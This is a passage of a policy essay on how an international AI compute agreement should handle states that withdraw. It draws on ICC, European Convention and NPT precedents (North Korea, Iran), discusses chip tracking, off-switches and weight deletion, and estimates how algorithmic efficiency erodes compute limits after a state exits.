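The ICC tries people for acts such as murder, which were crimes long before the Rome Statute. An AI agreement would set new rules for states and companies. Training a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is an ordinary business activity today, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used about that much, according to Scher and colleagues. Such training would become wrong only because states had agreed on a limit. People who accept that a murderer should never be safe from prosecution may not feel the same about a company that exceeded a compute limit.

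This weakens enforcement as well as the moral case. A person wanted by the ICC risks arrest when travelling, but a state cannot be arrested, and a penalty against it may fall on taxpayers who knew nothing of the breach. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. That would create individual suspects, but it would require wide agreement, which does not exist, that such research is among the worst things a person can do.

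The European Convention is the closer comparison, since its court judges states and can order them to pay. But its cases usually have a victim who can describe the harm and ask for compensation. The training run in the example may have hurt nobody so far. It matters because of what the state can do with the model, and a ruling on past conduct does little to limit that.

For these reasons, drafters of an AI agreement can learn more from the ICC about timing than about punishment. Its cases show the problems that arise when a rule depends on an open file, when one official controls that file, and when the evidence stays in the departing state. The same problems would arise under any treaty that allows investigations of its members.

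### Whether a strong clause would keep states from joining

The main objection is that states may refuse to sign an agreement they cannot fully leave. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compared a right of withdrawal to insurance. Governments cannot know how a treaty will turn out, so they may join more readily and accept stricter duties if they can leave when it goes badly. Helfer also saw a risk that if exit is very easy, states will leave as soon as their duties become inconvenient.

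Finke applies similar reasoning to AI and cites Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's 2010 analysis of 86 international agreements. Finke's proposed four months would be at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in those agreements, so most were longer. Governments' views of AI's risks and benefits may change faster than their views on most subjects, which would make the option to leave more valuable to them. Finke adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

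These arguments concern how easily a state can leave. Under the survival clause described here, a state could still leave and train what it likes afterwards. The clause would only stop it from escaping responsibility for earlier breaches. A government that intends to comply should therefore lose little by accepting the clause, while one that plans to cheat and leave would lose a lot. The clause might even encourage honest states to join, because they would have less reason to fear being cheated. This is an inference from how the clause would work, and evidence about exit clauses in general cannot confirm it.

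The clause would still place some burdens on honest states. A government might be liable for a company's secret training run if it had failed to supervise the company. It would also have to leave sensitive records abroad and might face false accusations for years. These burdens are one reason to restrict the clause to serious breaches and to set an end date. The clause could also reduce the penalty for a government that had made reasonable efforts to enforce the limit at home.

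It is somewhat reassuring that most of the world's states have joined the Rome Statute despite its survival clause, Article 127(2), and that 46 states remain in the European Convention despite Article 58. But the United States and China belong to neither treaty, and an AI agreement would need both countries. The United States stayed out of the ICC mainly for reasons other than the exit rule, so we can infer little from its absence about how it would react to a survival clause in an AI treaty.

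How much those two governments would accept probably depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Finke points out that states accepted international inspections of their nuclear activities, then an unprecedented intrusion, because they feared nuclear war. A government that feared AI as much would have a strong reason to want its rivals bound by a survival clause, and might accept being bound itself. If the great powers feared it less, drafters could drop the deposit and shorten the period for claims before giving up the rule that past breaches survive. That rule burdens an honest state the least, and without it a state could escape responsibility for any breach it kept hidden until its exit date.

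## Dealing with AI capabilities that a departing state keeps

A survival clause for past breaches would let the remaining members rule on a secret training run, but it would not stop a former member from using the model. The Rome Statute's exit rule has the same limit, since it covers only what a state did before leaving. The limit matters less for the Court, because Burundi gained nothing from its membership that would make new crimes easier. A state that leaves an AI agreement keeps its chips, models, methods and trained staff, and it may have acquired some of them through its membership.

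The capabilities a departing state keeps may all be lawful. A state could train a model within the agreement's limit, leave, and then continue training it without a limit. It would have broken no rule, so a panel would have nothing to judge. Nuclear treaties are a closer precedent than the Court, since a country can build reactors and learn to handle uranium while complying with the treaty, and then leave.

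### Article X and North Korea's exit

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all but five of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article X lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must describe those events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but Article X gives the Council no power to refuse an exit. The three-month period is in the text of Article X, which Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote in full, although Finke lists it as six months. The drafters took most of the article's wording from the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons.

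North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), then suspended the notice in June, one day before its exit would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice period and did not need to give notice again, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011). A month later the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found the country in further breach of its inspection agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The NPT's members issued no joint statement on whether the exit was valid.

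The legal status of that exit is still disputed. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it and that the United States considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. In June 2009, after North Korea had tested two nuclear devices, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1874, which demanded that the country retract its withdrawal announcement and return to the treaty. If the exit was invalid, North Korea broke the treaty, but a ruling that it did so would not have removed its plutonium.

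An AI agreement can at least close the loophole that North Korea used. The exit clause should allow a state to cancel a withdrawal notice but not suspend it, and any later notice should start a full new notice period.

### What the Security Council recommended in 2009

In Resolution 1887, adopted on 24 September 2009, the UN Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without delay. It also affirmed that a state stays responsible for violations it committed before leaving, much as a survival clause for past breaches would provide.

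Two other paragraphs deal with what the state keeps. Paragraph 18 encourages exporters to sell nuclear material and equipment only if the buyer agrees that the supplier may demand them back if the buyer ends or withdraws from its inspection agreement, or if the IAEA's board finds the buyer in breach of it. The supplier could also demand any plutonium or other special nuclear material that the buyer had made with the supplied items. Paragraph 20 urges exporters to require that inspections of supplied items continue even if the buyer ends its inspection agreement.

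The Council only "encourages" and "urges" exporters to set these conditions, so an exporter may sell without either. Both conditions also depend on a foreign supplier. North Korea produced its plutonium in a reactor it had built itself, so no supplier could have demanded the reactor's return.

### Inspections that end with membership and inspections that follow the item

The IAEA uses "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Agreements based on its model for NPT members, INFCIRC/153, cover all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state, but they stay in force only while the state is a party to the NPT. A state that leaves the treaty therefore ends the inspections too.

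An older set of IAEA rules, INFCIRC/66, applies to particular items, such as a reactor that one country has supplied to another. Paragraph 16 calls it desirable for agreements to provide for continued safeguards on the nuclear material these items produce. Inspections cover much less of the country under these rules, but they continue whether or not the state belongs to the NPT.

An AI agreement could use both kinds of duty. Members would declare all their large chip clusters, as MIRI's draft already requires, and would also allow inspection of each imported chip until the chip was destroyed. If a state left, it would no longer have to declare its clusters, but it would still have to allow inspection of the chips it had imported.

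### Iran's inspections since 2025

Iran shows that a state can shut inspectors out without leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That November the IAEA's board urged Iran to implement safeguards fully and to account for its enriched uranium. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how safeguards would resume at the attacked sites, as Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

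The dispute has since grown. The IAEA has reported Iran to the Security Council (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November 2026 Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The same month, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant and that he did not think leaving the NPT would be wise (Haberler, *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı*, 2026).

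Some Iranian lawmakers want Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported their bill in September. John's *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) reported that supporters hoped to fast-track it because they thought membership brought only losses. According to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026), Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security committee, said in late November that parliament would pass an exit law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave. The leaders had not announced such a decision.

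If Iran left, its inspection agreement would lapse after three months. A supplier's right of return might cover the fuel Russia provides for Bushehr, but it would not cover the uranium Iran has enriched itself.

A government that expects an attack has reason to fear that inspection records will help the attacker choose targets. Iran has objected to inspectors on this ground, and a state leaving the agreement MIRI drafted could do the same, because the draft allows military strikes. Other governments could not easily tell whether the state's fear was genuine or a pretext for hiding chips.

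### What can be done about each capability

Some of what a state keeps after leaving an AI agreement is physical material that inspectors can measure, like uranium, but not all of it is.

| Retained capability | Count it | Get it back | Disable it | Prove its destruction | Inspect it after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, if declared or in large clusters | Yes, if the supplier reserved the right and the state complies | Not reliably with today's chips | Yes | Yes, if the state allows access |
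| Model weights | No | No, because the state can keep a copy | Only by controlling the chips that run them | No | Only through the chips |
| Training methods | No | No | No | No | Partly, by interviewing researchers |
| Trained staff | Roughly | No | No | Does not apply | Partly, by interviewing them |
| Information about other members | Yes, if members log what they share | No, because the state can keep a copy | No, but it goes out of date | No | No |

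### Chips

Inspectors can count declared chips, check their serial numbers and watch workers destroy them, but finding chips that the state never declared is harder.

Ownership records help account for AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not show which building it is in. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

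Whether satellites can find a hidden cluster depends on its size. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips needs only the kind of chiller that hospitals and supermarkets use. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below that.

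Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The best time to find chips is therefore when a state joins, because members can then track every new chip from the factory and will know roughly what the state holds when it leaves.

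Members could also try to switch the chips off remotely. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would periodically need a new cryptographic licence, and would stop the part of the chip it controls if the licence ran out. The remaining members could stop issuing licences to a state that had left. Scher and colleagues suggest a version in which several parties must approve each renewal.

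No such chip is in use yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware measures by how close they are to working and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Off-switches and meters that count a chip's calculations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip firms started in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

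*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips without built-in controls will stay in use for a substantial period after new rules take effect. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) warns that a complete shutdown also stops harmless work on the same system. For example, a former member's hospitals might depend on the same chips as its weapons laboratory.

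Simpler measures could be used sooner. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready now, though it takes a lot of labour and is not continuous. Location checks could follow soon. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay shows the maximum distance to the chip. This would reveal that a chip had left its registered site, but not what it was computing.

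Software can identify AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers have shown this only in data centres whose operators cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work, as a former member might.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers in a trained AI model, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett, who works at MIRI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". A state could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. A cryptographic hash would not help, because it cannot show that no second copy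 exists.

The remaining members could instead try to control the chips that run the model, but this is much harder than controlling training. Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a cluster of only a few, which is far too small for a satellite to spot. If a member had trained a very dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, possibly for as long as the model remained dangerous.

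An exit clause cannot solve this problem, so drafters have to address it when they set the training limit. A model may be safe enough while inspectors monitor its use but too dangerous once they have gone. The limit should therefore be low enough that the other members could tolerate any member leaving with the most capable model the limit allows. If a developer has already published a model's weights, a state's exit does not change who has them.

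### Methods, staff and information about other members

A state that has learned a more efficient way to train models cannot give that knowledge back. Barnett classifies continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. Members can limit what a state learns before it leaves, for example by not circulating technical details that inspectors do not need. The agreement could also require a state to keep what it learned confidential after leaving, but a breach would be hard to detect if the state used the methods only at home.

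Trained staff are easier to identify. Relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project might struggle to hide it. Barnett describes a system in which officials track researchers and interview them regularly, and notes that it would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to take part. A departing state might refuse, and researchers could then avoid the system by moving there.

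Researchers also have rights, and no agreement should let members stop a scientist from going home. A scientist who stays abroad may leave family behind. It would be fairer for the remaining members to offer scientists work and residence, which could also attract witnesses to past breaches. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a state will need fewer human experts, and these offers will be much less useful.

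Finally, a departing state keeps what it has learned about other members. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the United States and China would know where other members keep their chip clusters. A state that left could use this to plan an attack or, perhaps more usefully, to learn which sites inspectors tend to miss. The technical body can reduce the damage by keeping detailed records to itself and telling members only whether a state has complied. Governments would then have to trust the technical body on evidence they could not check, which the two largest powers might refuse to do.

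### How much a notice period is worth

Inspectors who remove most of a state's chips gain less than they seem to, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast this happens. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests, and then fitted this equation:

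C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is the compute used to train it. k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C fixed while b rises at that rate, F must fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

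If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of g each year, the share still needed after t years is 1/g^t. The table applies this to a model that, on the day a state gives notice, would take 10^24 FLOP to train, the limit in MIRI's draft. It also shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need to train an equally capable model. On the day of notice, they would need about two years.

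| Time since notice | Compute needed, sixfold growth | Time on 16 H100s | Compute needed, threefold growth | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 13 months | 69% | 17 months |
| 12 months | 1/6 | 4 months | 1/3 | 8 months |
| 30 months | 1/88 | 8 days | 1/16 | 47 days |

Suppose a state has 100,000 chips when it gives notice, and inspectors remove all but 1,000 that it has hidden. If training efficiency grew sixfold a year, then thirty months after the notice those 1,000 chips could train a model that would have taken about 88,000 chips at the start. If efficiency grew threefold a year, they could train one that would have taken about 16,000. In the sixfold case, removing 99% of the chips would have reduced the state's original ability to train by only 12%.

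MIRI's draft would have inspectors certify that a departing state cannot build dangerous AI. By the same arithmetic, a certificate that was correct on the exit date could be wrong within two years. Eighteen months after the exit, any chips the state still had could do work that would have needed 15 times as many on the exit date in the sixfold case, or five times as many in the threefold case.

These figures are based on the assumptions that the rate of improvement is constant, that the state can get new methods from its own researchers or from published work, and that chip quality does not change. An agreement that restricted research, as MIRI's would, might slow the improvement considerably, although a state would be free to resume the research once it had left.

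The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found yearly reductions ranging from onefold (no improvement) to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama family they used. At fiftyfold a year, the compute needed would fall to about 1/17,700 of its original level in 30 months. Other estimates are closer to the two cases in the table. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives about 3.5-fold.

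Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast for small and large training runs, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, and that the benefit of both grows with the amount of compute. If so, a state with a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table's estimates. For 16 chips, the threefold case or less seems a better guess than the sixfold one. Even then, a drafter should not count on any compute limit to hold for many years after a state leaves.

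### Longer notice or longer inspection

A longer notice period would give inspectors more time to find chips and the other members more time to prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, is a precedent for two years' notice (Finke). Japan gave that notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed for everyone at the end of 1936.

But long notice would hurt a member trying to stay ahead of an outsider, the situation behind Finke's four-month notice period. A long wait also tempts a government to cheat instead of giving notice. Because efficiency keeps rising, any chips that inspectors miss can do more after 30 months than after 12. A 12-month notice period would probably achieve more than 30 months if it banned new chips from the first day, so that the state could not stockpile before leaving, and the longer period had no such ban.

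Inspections that continue after a state leaves deal better with that problem, since inspectors can keep checking as the risk changes. They would cover only chips that the state obtained under the agreement, as under INFCIRC/66. But they require a former member to keep admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres. Iran has kept inspectors out of most of its sites while still a member of the NPT, so a state that has left an AI agreement could surely do the same.

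The remaining members would need to offer a former member a reason to keep admitting inspectors. They could continue selling it replacement chips and spare parts for as long as it did so. These sales would become more valuable to the state as its chips wore out, but a state that wanted only to run an existing model on a few chips would have little need for them.

### Chips abroad and chips on loan

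Members could place important data centres in third countries, where other members could seize or destroy them if their owner left the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention this option in their notes. It would need neither new technology nor the departing state's consent at the time.

A government would take a large risk by agreeing to rely on chips in another country. The host could cut off access during an unrelated dispute, or leave the agreement itself. Few states would run military or intelligence work on chips abroad, so they would want exceptions, and each exception would leave chips at home. The arrangement also wouldn't stop a state from copying model weights to its own territory before giving notice of withdrawal.

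A less demanding option is to supply chips on condition that the state return them if it leaves the agreement. The chips would sit on its own soil, and the sales contract would require their return, as Resolution 1887 recommends for nuclear equipment. Suppliers are in a strong position to insist on this. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

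A departing state may keep its chips even if the supplier has a right to demand them back, and the supplier's realistic response is to refuse to sell it more. Smuggled chips would not be covered by any contract. The condition would also constrain the United States and China least, though their exits would matter most. The United States controls much of the chip supply through its companies and allies, and China makes some of its own chips.

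Remote off-switches would avoid the need to collect anything, but the sovereignty objection applies most strongly to them, because a government would be letting foreigners turn off computers that its economy and perhaps its armed forces relied on. Ansari thinks many states would find this unacceptable if one country held the power. Requiring several governments to agree before a licence lapsed would make abuse less likely, but would also let one ally of the departing state keep the chips running.

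### Agreed responses and the risk that states stay out

The NPT's members had no common plan when North Korea left. In 2009 the Security Council noted that they were still discussing how to respond together to a notice of withdrawal. An AI agreement could list in advance what the remaining members will do on the day a state gives notice, such as stopping chip exports to it, ending its access to cloud computing and sharing intelligence about its data centres.

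Such a list would make clear what a state would lose by leaving, and members would not have to negotiate during a crisis. It could also punish a state that had a good reason to leave, such as another member's cheating, so the agreement could let an independent panel suspend the measures in that case. It would be harder to ensure that members apply the measures, since a government that profits from selling chips might look for an excuse not to. Barnett also raises the possibility of military force but doubts that leaders would always be willing to commit to it. A modest export ban that members apply would be better than a threat that nobody believes.

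Each of these measures makes leaving harder, and a government may respond by never joining. A state that stays out accepts no inspections at all. MIRI's draft would deny AI chips to most states that don't join. That gives a state without its own chip industry a reason to join, but the United States and China have much less reason to.

The order in which drafters give up these measures therefore matters. Off-switches and data centres abroad require the biggest concessions from governments, and off-switches would not be widely available for years. A register of chips, inspection duties that follow each chip, a right of return and an agreed halt to exports require smaller concessions, and members could write all four into sales contracts and export rules now. Together, these four measures would slow down a former member that wanted to train larger models. They would do little about models it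 had already trained, so the limit on training has to be low enough before any member leaves.
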